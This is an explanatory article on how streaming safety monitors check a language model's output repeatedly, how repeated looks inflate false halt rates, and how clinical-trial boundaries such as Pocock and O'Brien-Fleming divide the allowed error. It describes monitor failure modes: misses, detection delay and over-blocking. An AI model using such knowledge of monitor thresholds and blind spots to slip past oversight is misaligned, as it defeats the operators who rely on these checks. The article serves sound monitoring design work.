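# Controlling false halts when a safety monitor checks one AI generation many times

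## What does a monitor do while a model is writing, and what is a false halt?

A safety monitor reads a language model's output as the model writes it, and stops the output if it looks dangerous. Companies run monitors on chatbots and on AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. A monitor usually checks the same output many times, and each check is another chance of a false halt, which is when the monitor stops harmless output. Many of the remedies come from clinical trials, which have the same problem because researchers look at results as they accumulate and may end a trial early.

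### One harmless answer, four looks

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model chooses each one based on the user's prompt and everything it has written so far. One complete output is a *generation*. For an agent, a generation is one complete run of steps. The part of a generation produced so far is the *prefix*.

The monitor gives the prefix a *score*, where a higher score means more suspicion. Each comparison of the score with a *threshold* is a *look*, or checkpoint. The monitor halts the generation at the first look where the score crosses the threshold. If no look produces a halt, the user gets the whole answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) define their monitor this way in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study the same rule with a single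 fixed threshold in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, where a look can follow each token, reasoning step or reply in a conversation.

In an invented example, a gardener asks how to store an old bottle of organophosphate insecticide and what to do if some gets on the skin. The answer is 800 tokens long. The monitor checks it every 200 tokens, the default spacing in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a manual page for the company's guardrail software.

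| Look | Tokens so far | What the newest part covers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Storage in the original bottle, away from food | 0.15 |
| 2 | 400 | How the chemical disables a nerve enzyme, and the symptoms of poisoning | 0.71 |
| 3 | 600 | First aid: remove clothing, wash, phone a poison centre | 0.34 |
| 4 | 800 | Disposal at a hazardous-waste site | 0.12 |

With the threshold at 0.80, the answer passes all four looks, but at 0.70 the monitor halts it at the second look. The model has not yet written the first-aid advice, so the gardener never sees it. This is a *false halt*, meaning that the monitor stopped a generation that would have been harmless to the end. Papers often call it a false alarm.

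The second score is high partly because the text so far describes poisoning but not yet how to wash the poison off. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes the over-blocking of sensitive but benign text to this lack of future tokens. One response is to make the score a forecast. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are. They built the training targets by having four models write four continuations each, running a safety judge on the completed texts and averaging the results. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain nothing harmful yet, but most of what could follow does, so the prefix should score high. For the gardener's answer at token 400, a forecasting monitor would have to estimate how often such a passage turns into instructions for poisoning someone. That may help, but the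 estimate can also be wrong.

When a monitor halts one of Anthropic's models, the developer's program receives partial text and then a marker giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so a team that watches only its error rate will not notice it. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, clear the conversation, or send the request to another model.

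Whether a halt counts as false depends on what the operator has decided to block. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, and expected many false positives as a result. The company reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests handed to a less capable model by about 85% in testing. It deliberately kept a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, and still treated toxicology as dual-use. The gardener's question is close to that margin.

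### Showing the text or holding it back

The operator also decides when the user sees the text. A cautious operator waits until the model has finished and every check has passed. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to the company's guardrail software, describes this as the default. The user never sees unsafe content that the checks catch, but has to wait for the text. The operator can instead stream the text as the model produces it and run the checks in parallel, but then violating content may appear briefly before a check stops it.

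Checking the text in chunks is a compromise. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that, by default, the guardrail in Amazon's cloud service buffers one or more chunks and scans them before passing them on. An asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. NVIDIA's default is to send each chunk to the user before checking it, but a single setting reverses the order. Each NVIDIA check reads the new tokens along with the last 50 from the previous chunk, so that a sentence spanning two chunks is not judged in separate halves.

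A guardrail that checks text before showing it removes the exposure but still checks the answer repeatedly. If it buffers 200 tokens at a time, it checks the gardener's answer four times. With chunks of 50 tokens, a setting NVIDIA suggests for low latency, it checks sixteen times. To check only once, an operator has to wait until the answer is complete.

For some OpenAI models, classifiers read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) and pause the stream if those suggest that harmful content is coming, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A separate check then determines whether to block the generation or let it resume. The user sees a notice about additional safety checks, then either the rest of the answer or the message "This content can't be shown", according to OpenAI's help page.

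An operator cannot take back text that a user has already read. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference* that a service that judges only complete outputs must either show users harmful text before withdrawing it or make everyone wait. An operator who streams output therefore wants to check the text early and often. Early checks can be informative. When Mishra and colleagues gave their classifiers only the first 30% of each response, the classifiers kept about 85–95% of their full-response performance on a measure of how well they identify harmful answers. Still, the monitor has the least text to judge at these early checks.

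### The same problem as a hypothesis test

In statistics, a test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a default claim that the tester rejects only when the data would be surprising if it were true. For a monitor, the null hypothesis is "this generation is harmless to the end", and a halt amounts to rejecting it. A false halt is therefore a *type I error*, which means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. If the monitor never stops a harmful generation, that is a *miss*, or in statistical terms a *type II error*, because the monitor failed to reject a false null hypothesis. Schirmer and colleagues draw the same parallel.

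Three more terms recur:

- *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false; for a monitor, that is the share of harmful generations it stops.
- A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one at hand.
- A *z-score* is the distance between a result and the value the null hypothesis leads one to expect, in standard deviations (a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely results scatter).

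Suppose harmless generations average 0.25 at the second look, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The gardener's 0.71 then has a z-score of (0.71 − 0.25) / 0.20 = 2.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the p-value is about 0.01, meaning that roughly one harmless generation in a hundred scores at least that high at that look. The common rule of rejecting whenever p is below 0.05 would halt the answer. That rule is meant for a single look. Applying it at 100 looks raised the false-positive probability to 37.6% in a simulated school trial in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026).

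The null hypothesis here is partly about text the model has not yet written. Once a monitor has halted a generation, nobody finds out how it would have ended, so live traffic alone cannot show which halts were false. Researchers therefore let generations run to the end, label each one harmful or harmless, and replay the monitor over them. Halting a harmful generation before *harm onset*, the point where its content first becomes harmful, is not an error, because the label applies to the whole generation.

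### Counting false halts, misses and delay

A hypothetical replay of this kind has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful generations, all the same length. The monitor checks each generation after every quarter of its length. The table counts the first halt in each one.

| Generations | Halt at 25% | Halt at 50% | Halt at 75% | Halt at 100% | No halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to the end | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 980 | 1,000 |
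| Harmful | 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

The *false halt rate* is the share of harmless generations that the monitor stops at any look, which here is (8 + 6 + 4 + 2) / 1,000 = 2%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful generations that it never stops, which here is 15 / 100 = 15%, so the power is 85%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines its miss rate and false alarm rate the same way, each as a fraction of its own class. The largest false halt rate that an operator will accept is called *alpha*, or in many papers a false-alarm budget.

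The rate of false halts depends on whether it is calculated per look or per generation. The monitor in the table made 3,960 looks at 1,000 harmless generations and halted 20 times, which is 0.5% of looks but 2% of generations. The 2% is the share of users who lost their answers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes this point about agents, where the operator experiences false alarms per task or per run, while researchers usually validate the monitor on separate rows of a dataset. A figure per look is still useful for some calculations. It is called the *per-look false alarm rate*, the chance that one given look flags a harmless generation. At the first look in the table, it is 8 / 1,000 = 0.8%.

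*Detection delay* measures how much of a harmful generation the model produces before the halt. Schirmer and colleagues express it as a fraction of the generation, averaged over the harmful generations the monitor catches. In the table that gives (30 × 25% + 30 × 50% + 15 × 75% + 10 × 100%) / 85, or about 51%. Because the average leaves out the 15 misses, a monitor can look quick by catching only the obvious cases. A delay figure therefore means little without the miss rate.

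Other researchers measure delay from the onset of harm, which better reflects what a user is exposed to. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), the monitor ToRA had a median delay of 5 tokens at a 5% false-alarm budget and caught 83.6% of 813 unsafe responses. Cutting the budget to 1% raised the median delay from 5 to 8.3 tokens for ToRA and from 7 to 17 for a rival monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream.

However, the exact token where unsafe content begins is hard to identify. Kavumba and colleagues used 813 unsafe responses whose annotations mark a span of text, not a token, so they counted a first alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence and late if it came afterwards. Their largest monitor was on time for 92.6% of the responses, late for 2.5%, and missed 4.9%.

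### When harm is rare

The proportion of halts that are false depends on how common harmful generations are, even though the false halt rate and the miss rate do not. Suppose that 1 generation in 10,000 is harmful. A million generations then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with a 1% false halt rate stops 9,999 of the harmless ones, so even if it catches every harmful generation, only about 1% of its halts are correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls overlooking this the base-rate fallacy, a term from psychology.

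A rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy, or roughly 1 in 12,000. Violations in other categories were more common, at a few per 10,000. Harmful responses are far more common in research datasets. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where about half of the prompts are labeled malicious, 3.66% of the responses are harmful. A monitor that caught every harmful generation in that corpus, with the same 1% false halt rate, would produce about one false halt for every four harmful generations it stopped, and would seem to work well.

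*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports this deterioration in real detectors. One of them ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, an estimated one in 250 of its alerts was true.

Figures like these are why *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) says the tolerable false positive rate for deployed classifiers is often below 1%. An operator can reach such a rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses more unsafe texts. At a 1% false positive rate, a fine-tuned safety classifier in that paper caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning first, and 13.8% when it reasoned before giving its verdict.

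## How much do repeated looks raise the false halt rate?

If each look has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless generation, a monitor that looks ten times halts more than 1% of harmless generations, unless every look flags the same ones. The increase depends on the number of looks and on how strongly the scores at different looks are correlated.

### Independent looks

Let p be the per-look false alarm rate, the same at each of n looks. Suppose also that the looks are independent, so that the result of one is no help in predicting another. A harmless generation passes one look with probability 1 − p, and passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the monitor halts it, which gives:

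false halt rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 5%, Gao calculates a rate of 22.6% for 5 looks, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. The rate also rises with more looks when p is smaller. At p = 1%, a monitor would wrongly halt 3.9% of harmless 800-token answers like the gardener's if it checked every 200 tokens, and 14.9% if it checked every 50.

Gao points out that collecting more single checks does not reveal the false halt rate, because they do not show how the checks within one task are correlated. *SentGuard* (2026) therefore counts false positives per response for monitors that check after every sentence, which is a stricter measure than one check of the full response.

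### Limits that hold under any dependence

Gao also gives limits that need no assumption about how the looks are related:

p ≤ false halt rate ≤ np (or 100%, if np is larger than that)

Suppose we replay a monitor over 1,000 harmless generations with 20 looks each, and it keeps scoring after its first flag. At every look it flags 50 generations, or 5%. The false halt rate is at least 5%, because later looks can only add to the 50 generations flagged at the first. It stays at 5% if the monitor flags the same 50 every time. The rate is highest if the monitor flags a different 50 every time, because no generation is flagged twice and all 20 × 50 = 1,000 are halted. If the looks were independent, the monitor would halt about 642. By the same reasoning, when the per-look rate varies, the false halt rate lies between the largest per-look rate and the sum of them all.

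A range of 5% to 100% is too wide to be much use, but the range narrows when the per-look rate p is small. Twenty looks at 0.1% each give an overall false halt rate of at most 2%, and independent looks would give 1.98%. An operator who accepts 2% can therefore allow 0.1% at each look without knowing how the looks depend on each other, though this is stricter than necessary if they overlap heavily.

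### Looks at accumulating data

A monitor's looks usually overlap heavily because each prefix contains the one before. When the monitor reads the gardener's answer at token 800, it has already scored the first 600 tokens. Most answers that looked harmless at token 600 still look harmless at token 800.

Clinical trials have the same overlap, because each interim analysis includes all the earlier patients. The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated its effect in 1969. The problem was already well known but had rarely been quantified. In 1940, William Feller had discussed whether some results in card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception came from stopping at a favourable moment.

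The standard calculation assumes that two treatments are equally effective and that patients' responses follow a bell curve. Researchers test the difference after each equal-sized batch of patients and stop if p < 0.05 (a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction). The total at look k is the total at an earlier look j plus new, independent data. In *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, Zhang derives from this that the z-scores at the two looks have a correlation of √(j/k), where 0 is the correlation of independent scores and 1 means the scores always move together. The correlation is √(1/2) = 0.71 between the first and second looks, 0.95 between the ninth and tenth, and only 0.32 between the first and tenth.

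The table compares this case with the two extremes, identical scores and independent scores, when each look has a 5% false alarm rate. The figures for accumulating data come from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978).

| Looks | Identical scores | Accumulating data | Independent scores | Upper limit (np) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 9.8% | 10% |
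| 5 | 5% | 14% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% | 64.2% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 32% | 92.3% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 53% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The 37% for 100 looks agrees with the 37.6% from the simulated school trial mentioned earlier. The error rate grows much more slowly when the looks are correlated. Twenty looks at accumulating data raise it about as much as five or six independent looks, and a hundred raise it about as much as nine. Even so, five looks at accumulating data nearly triple the error rate.

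Uncorrected looks were common when Pocock was writing. In a survey of cancer trials, 33 of the 40 investigators who replied had analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Doctors found the mathematics hard to read, which was part of the problem. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with the first simple table, published in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%.

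### Why the rate still tends to 100%

Pocock's own table has one more row, for an infinite number of tests, where the error rate is 100%. The rate gets that high because looks that are far apart remain almost independent, even though neighbouring looks become more and more alike. Suppose researchers test after 100 patients, then after 10,000, then after a million. At each later test, 99% of the data is new, and the correlation with the previous test is only √(1/100) = 0.1. Each test therefore has an almost independent 5% chance of a false positive, and in an endless series of such tests a false positive is certain to occur eventually. But each test in this series needs 100 times as much data as the last, so the rate rises slowly and has only reached 53% after 1,000 equally spaced looks.

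The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the z-score of a growing sum will, with probability 1, eventually pass any fixed threshold. A higher fixed threshold therefore only delays the false positive.

Because a generation ends, its false halt rate may stay far below 100%. A monitor's score also may not be a z-score, which keeps the same spread however much data there is. Some scores may fluctuate less as the text grows, in which case late looks add few false halts. The result matters most for an agent that runs for hours under a monitor whose score keeps fluctuating.

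### Where a monitor's looks fall

A single token can move a monitor's score sharply, even when two successive prefixes of the gardener's answer share 799 tokens out of 800. Checking after every token can therefore raise the false halt rate more than slightly above p. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates, at every token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe, and reports that a single threshold on this probability is crossed by isolated spikes. Each spike is another chance of a false halt. The looks are still not independent, because the user's question, the subject and most of the text stay the same.

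A generation's subject alone can make the results of repeated looks strongly correlated. Suppose that 10% of harmless generations discuss poisons, that each look flags half of these at random, and that the monitor never flags the other 90%. The per-look false alarm rate is 5%. After ten looks, the monitor has halted nearly all of the poison-related generations, so the false halt rate is about 10%, far below the 40.1% for independent looks. Further looks would barely raise it. But all of the false halts would affect people asking harmless questions about poisons, who would almost never get a complete answer.

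A monitor's scores also tend to be more closely related if it rereads the whole prefix at each look than if it sees only the latest chunk with a short overlap, as NVIDIA's software does by default. Checking more often within the same text usually raises the false halt rate less than the formula for independent looks suggests, because the additional looks fall between existing ones and share most of their text. The 14.9% calculated above for sixteen looks at the gardener's answer is therefore probably too high, but the limits allow anything from 1% to 16%. Finding the actual rate requires replaying the monitor over complete harmless generations.

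### Long answers and short ones

Under a single fixed threshold, like the one Schirmer and colleagues use, long generations face more looks than short ones do.

If a monitor checks every 200 tokens and has a 1% false alarm rate at each look, a harmless 200-token answer has a 1% chance of a false halt. A harmless 2,000-token answer gets ten looks. If the looks are independent, its chance of a false halt is 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%. If the scores behave like accumulating trial data, the chance is about 5%, since by Pocock's calculation ten tests at 1.06% each give an overall error rate of 5%. The chance stays at 1% only if all ten scores are identical.

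The overall false halt rate can hide a much higher rate for long answers. Suppose 90% of harmless answers have 200 tokens, 10% have 2,000, and the looks are independent. The monitor then halts 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9.6% = 1.9% of all harmless answers, which may seem acceptable. But slightly more than half of the false halts fall on the long answers, where each halt can destroy much more work. If users start asking for longer answers, the overall rate rises even if the monitor and its threshold stay the same.

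*TRACE* (2026) reports a similar concentration in real detectors. It sorts safe responses into five equal groups by length and measures the false positives in each, for its own detector and for a rival, Kelp. On one dataset, S-Eval, most of each detector's false positives came from the longest fifth, which would have had about 20% of them if length made no difference. Long responses may differ in subject from short ones, so the number of looks may not fully explain the result. The extra looks also give a detector more opportunities to catch a long harmful response.

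### Why calibrated probabilities do not solve the problem

Some monitors express their score as a probability that the generation is harmful. Such a score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual frequencies, so that 90% of prefixes with a score of 0.9 belong to harmful generations. Halting at a calibrated score of 0.99 does not limit the false halt rate to 1%, even for a single look, because calibration concerns the share of flagged generations that are harmless, while the false halt rate is the share of harmless generations that the monitor flags.

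*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor with calibrated scores far exceeds its target false halt rate. The paper studies agents that can fail at a task, so a false halt means stopping a run that would have succeeded. With the paper's scores reversed so that higher means more suspicious, 99% of runs score 0.995 and the other 1% score 0.5. Out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 get the high score, and because the scores are calibrated, 495 of these would succeed. Of the 1,000 with the lower score, 500 would succeed. A monitor that halts at 0.99 therefore stops 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false halt rate of about 50% against a target of 1%.

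The example is extreme because almost every run fails. When harm is rare, a calibrated monitor with a threshold of 0.99 makes very few false halts at any one look, but they can still accumulate over repeated looks. Suppose 90 of 1,000 generations are harmful. At every look, the monitor gives a score of 0.9 to all 90 harmful generations and 10 harmless ones, and a score of 0 to the rest. It is perfectly calibrated at each look because 90 of the 100 generations scored 0.9 are harmful and none of those scored 0 are. With a threshold of 0.9 and a single look, it wrongly halts 10 of the 910 harmless generations, or 1.1%. If the 10 are different at each look, it has wrongly halted 100, or 11%, after ten looks. Fewer than half of its 190 halts are then correct, even though the score was 0.9 each time.

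This happens because each score is calibrated without regard to earlier scores. In this example, a generation whose score jumps from 0 to 0.9 is certain to be harmless, so a monitor that took the jump into account would not halt it. If scores were calibrated against the whole history, at least 90% of halts would be correct. The false halt rate would still depend on how common harmful generations are.

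An operator who has promised to stop at most 1% of harmless generations needs to correct for repeated looks. Some statisticians have argued that no correction is needed, because Anscombe observed in 1954 that conclusions based on posterior probabilities (the probability of a hypothesis once the data are in) do not depend on the stopping rule. That may be a reasonable view of what the data show, but it does not keep the false halt rate within the promised limit.

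Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial in which both groups had the same 30% response rate. They looked 20 times, after every 10 patients per group, and stopped when the posterior probability that the treatment was better exceeded 0.975. The trial wrongly declared the treatment better about 13.5% of the time, rather than the 2.5% that the threshold might suggest. To bring the rate down to 2.5%, they had to raise the threshold to about 0.998.

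## How do Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries divide the allowed error among planned looks?

Researchers who look at a trial five times need higher thresholds than researchers who look once. A list of thresholds, one for each look, is called a *boundary*. Many boundaries give the same overall error rate, alpha. Pocock's boundary has the same threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and falls with each look. The choice of boundary affects when false positives occur, how soon a trial can stop and how many patients it may need.

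### Why trials look early

Patients join a large trial over months or years. If early results show that the new treatment works, later patients in the comparison group get an inferior treatment unnecessarily. *GSD intro*, a manual page for the statistics software Stata, traces the modern theory of sequential analysis to weapons testing. In 1943 Abraham Wald devised a test that a researcher could update after every observation, and the US military restricted access to his report for two years.

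Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, argued that waiting for a fixed number of patients was ethically unjustified and that fully sequential designs, which analyse the data after every patient, were often impracticable. His compromise, called a *group sequential design*, was to divide the patients into equal groups and test all the data so far after each group.

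### The joint normal model

Let Z_k be the z-score at look k, calculated from all the data so far. The *information fraction* t_k is the share of the total expected evidence collected by look k. It is usually the number of patients so far divided by the planned maximum, so five equally spaced looks have fractions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

He, Cro and Billot (2025), in *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials*, set out the standard model. If the treatment has no effect, each z-score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the z-scores are jointly normal. This means that any weighted sum of them also follows a bell curve, so their correlations determine every probability the designer needs. For a look j before look k:

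correlation of Z_j and Z_k = √(t_j / t_k)

With equally spaced looks, this correlation is the √(j/k) from the previous section. If the treatment works, the correlations stay the same, but the average z-score grows in proportion to √t_k. Quadrupling the data doubles the average z-score, so a real effect is easier to detect at later looks.

Suppose the trial stops only when the new treatment looks better, just as a monitor halts only on high scores. With thresholds c_1 to c_K, the overall error rate is the sum of the chances that the first false positive comes at each look:

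alpha = P(Z_1 ≥ c_1) + P(Z_1 < c_1 and Z_2 ≥ c_2) + … + P(no earlier crossing and Z_K ≥ c_K)

Setting the overall error rate equal to alpha gives one equation with K unknown thresholds, which has infinitely many solutions. A designer therefore chooses a shape for the boundary that leaves only one unknown constant. A computer then adjusts that constant until the calculated error rate equals alpha.

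Armitage, McPherson and Rowe's 1969 method makes the calculation manageable by splitting it into steps, each an integral over one variable. The computer starts with the bell curve for the first look and cuts off the part above c_1, which represents the trials that have stopped. It then spreads out what remains to allow for the random contribution of the next group of patients, cuts off the part above c_2, and so on. The total area cut off is the error rate. Stata's *gsbounds* command approximates each integral at 237 points by default, according to its manual page.

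### A constant threshold or a falling one

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, c_k = c. O'Brien and Fleming proposed c_k = c√(K/k) in 1979, with a different constant c. For five equal looks and a one-sided alpha of 0.025, c is 2.413 for Pocock and 2.040 for O'Brien-Fleming.

The table lists each threshold converted to a one-sided p-value. Its false-positive columns show how many of 10,000 trials of a useless treatment stop at each look, based on gsDesign software output in *Group Sequential Methods*, an online worked example.

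| Look | Pocock threshold | p-value | False positives | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | p-value | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.0079 | 79 | 4.56 | 0.0000025 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.0079 | 59 | 3.23 | 0.0006 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.0079 | 45 | 2.63 | 0.0042 | 38 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.0079 | 37 | 2.28 | 0.0113 | 83 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.0079 | 31 | 2.04 | 0.0207 | 122 |

Both boundaries produce 250 false positives in total, apart from rounding. Pocock's boundary divides them unevenly, even though its threshold never changes. Almost a third come at the first look, because many trials that would cross the threshold later have already crossed it and stopped. Under O'Brien-Fleming, almost half come at the last look and almost none at the first.

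The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is also constant, but on a different scale. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, the trial stops when the accumulated total, rather than the standardised score, passes a fixed value. The total is Z_k multiplied by √k, and each group of patients adds a random amount to it with a standard deviation of 1. The fixed value is 4.56 at every look. By chance, the total reaches 4.56 after five groups in about 2% of trials, but after one group in only about 1 in 400,000.

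For the many statistical tests that do not produce a z-score, Pocock suggested comparing the test's p-value with the threshold's p-value. Stata quotes a textbook that calls this approximation "remarkably accurate", but warns that it does not help if the new data's contribution depends on the earlier data.

### An even split, a strict rule and a family of shapes

The simplest correction divides alpha evenly, testing each look at

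p < alpha / K

The *Bonferroni correction* divides alpha equally among the looks. With five looks and an alpha of 2.5%, each look requires p < 0.005, or a z-score of 2.58. The overall error rate stays within alpha however the looks are correlated, because it cannot exceed the upper limit np from the previous section. On accumulating trial data the true rate is only about 1.6%, so about a third of the allowance goes unused. Pocock's threshold is lower, at 2.41, because his calculation accounts for the correlation between looks. An operator who does not know how a monitor's scores are correlated cannot safely lower the threshold in the same way.

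The *Haybittle-Peto rule* requires very strong evidence at every interim look and applies an ordinary test at the end. The version in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* uses a two-sided p < 0.001 at the interim looks, which is a z-score of 3.29, and p < 0.05 at the last. With four interim looks, the one-sided error rate is at most 2.5% + 4 × 0.05% = 2.7%. Some trialists ignore this small excess over 2.5%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, quotes a trial report that left its final p-values unadjusted because the trial had used this rule. Others keep the error at exactly alpha. *Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs for Normally Distributed Outcome Variables* (2017) sets the interim z-score thresholds at 3 and solves for the last one, which is between 1.96 and 2.06 with five looks.

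Wang and Tsiatis joined the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming shapes in a single family in 1987:

c_k = C × t_k^(Δ − 1/2)

Setting Δ to 1/2 makes the exponent zero, which gives Pocock's constant threshold. Setting Δ to 0 gives O'Brien-Fleming's threshold, C/√t_k. Setting it to 0.25 gives an intermediate boundary, with thresholds of 3.19, 2.69, 2.43, 2.26 and 2.14 at five looks. The designer must recompute C for each alpha and number of looks. According to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), gsDesign accepts at most 30 looks for this family. That is plenty for a clinical trial, but a monitor that checks after every token exceeds the limit within a few sentences.

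### One trial read against six boundaries

Suppose the z-scores at five equally spaced looks are 1.5, 2.5, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.1. The table compares them with each boundary and with an uncorrected threshold of 1.96.

| Look | z-score | Uncorrected | Pocock | Bonferroni | Wang-Tsiatis, Δ = 0.25 | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.19 | 4.56 | 3.29 |
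| 2 | 2.5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.69 | 3.23 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.43 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.14 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Stops at look | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The uncorrected rule and Pocock's boundary both stop the trial at the second look, with 40% of the data. Over five looks, however, the uncorrected rule would stop a trial of a useless treatment about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Pocock's boundary (both one-sided error rates).

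Under O'Brien-Fleming, the trial stops when its accumulated total reaches a fixed threshold of 4.56. The totals at the five looks are 1.5, 3.5, 4.50, 4.4 and 4.7, so the trial nearly stops at the third look and does stop at the last. Its final z-score of 2.1 would not have been enough to stop under Pocock.

If the second and third z-scores had both been 2.3, Pocock's boundary would never have stopped the trial. The trial would have ended with a z-score of 2.1 and no positive result, although 2.1 would have been enough with a single analysis. Stata suggests that researchers whose final z-score falls between 1.96 and 2.41 will probably regret choosing Pocock's boundary.

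If these were a monitor's scores for a harmful answer, Pocock's boundary would halt the answer after 40% of the text. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary would not trigger a halt until the answer was complete, which is too late if the user has been reading along.

### What early stopping costs

To compare the trade-offs, designers usually give each design the same chance of detecting a real effect, called its power. The gsDesign output in *Group Sequential Methods* uses five looks and 90% power. The table shows when trials stop if the treatment works as well as the designers assumed.

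| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| No positive result | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Nearly half of the Pocock trials stop by the second look, compared with about one in eight under O'Brien-Fleming. On average, Pocock trials therefore need 32% fewer patients than a trial with a single analysis, and O'Brien-Fleming trials need 25% fewer.

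However, a Pocock trial that runs to the end needs 20.7% more patients than the single-analysis trial, while an O'Brien-Fleming trial needs 2.6% more. The extra patients make up for the higher threshold at the last look. If the treatment does not work, few trials stop early under either boundary, so the average Pocock trial is 17.7% larger than a single-analysis trial. For 80% power, Stata gives maximum sample size increases of 22.9% for Pocock, 7.2% for Wang-Tsiatis with Δ = 0.25, and 2.8% for O'Brien-Fleming.

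*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* shows a similar gap in a real multiple myeloma trial, which it redesigned with three analyses, close approximations to the two boundaries, and the option to stop early for lack of benefit. The Pocock version needed 838 patients and the O'Brien-Fleming version needed 702.

When a trial cannot recruit extra patients, using Pocock's boundary lowers its power. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, compared several designs with the same maximum of 1,000 patients. O'Brien-Fleming had the highest power for every effect size but needed the most patients on average, while Pocock was among the designs with the lowest power and the fewest patients on average. By interpolation from the figures above, a trial with just enough patients for 90% power with one analysis would have about 89% power with five O'Brien-Fleming looks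 and about 83% with five Pocock looks.

The same applies to a monitor, because an operator cannot lengthen an answer to collect more evidence. If the monitor's scores behaved like trial data, Pocock boundaries would lead to earlier halts but more misses.

Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs*, estimated how one interim look would have affected 2,738 published animal experiments. They had only the final z-scores, so they used the joint normal model to simulate earlier ones. For example, if an experiment ended with a z-score of 2.1, its z-score with two-thirds of the data would have averaged 1.7, with a standard deviation of 0.58, whether or not the treatment worked.

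In these simulations, Pocock's boundary stopped 20.1% of the experiments early and O'Brien-Fleming's stopped 15.7%. The share with a positive result fell from 27.8% without an interim look to 26.3% under Pocock and 27.4% under O'Brien-Fleming. Nobody knows which of the lost positive results were real. The Haybittle-Peto rule gave slightly more positive results (28%) than no interim look, but Held and colleagues used a loose interim threshold of p < 0.01, which let the error rate exceed 5%.

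Adding looks raises the last threshold less under O'Brien-Fleming than under Pocock. Going from two looks to ten raises O'Brien-Fleming's last threshold only from 1.98 to 2.09, because the additional early looks have such high thresholds that they use little of the error. Its first threshold rises from 2.80 to 6.60, so the first of ten looks is very unlikely to cause a halt. With ten looks, Pocock's threshold is 2.56 at every look.

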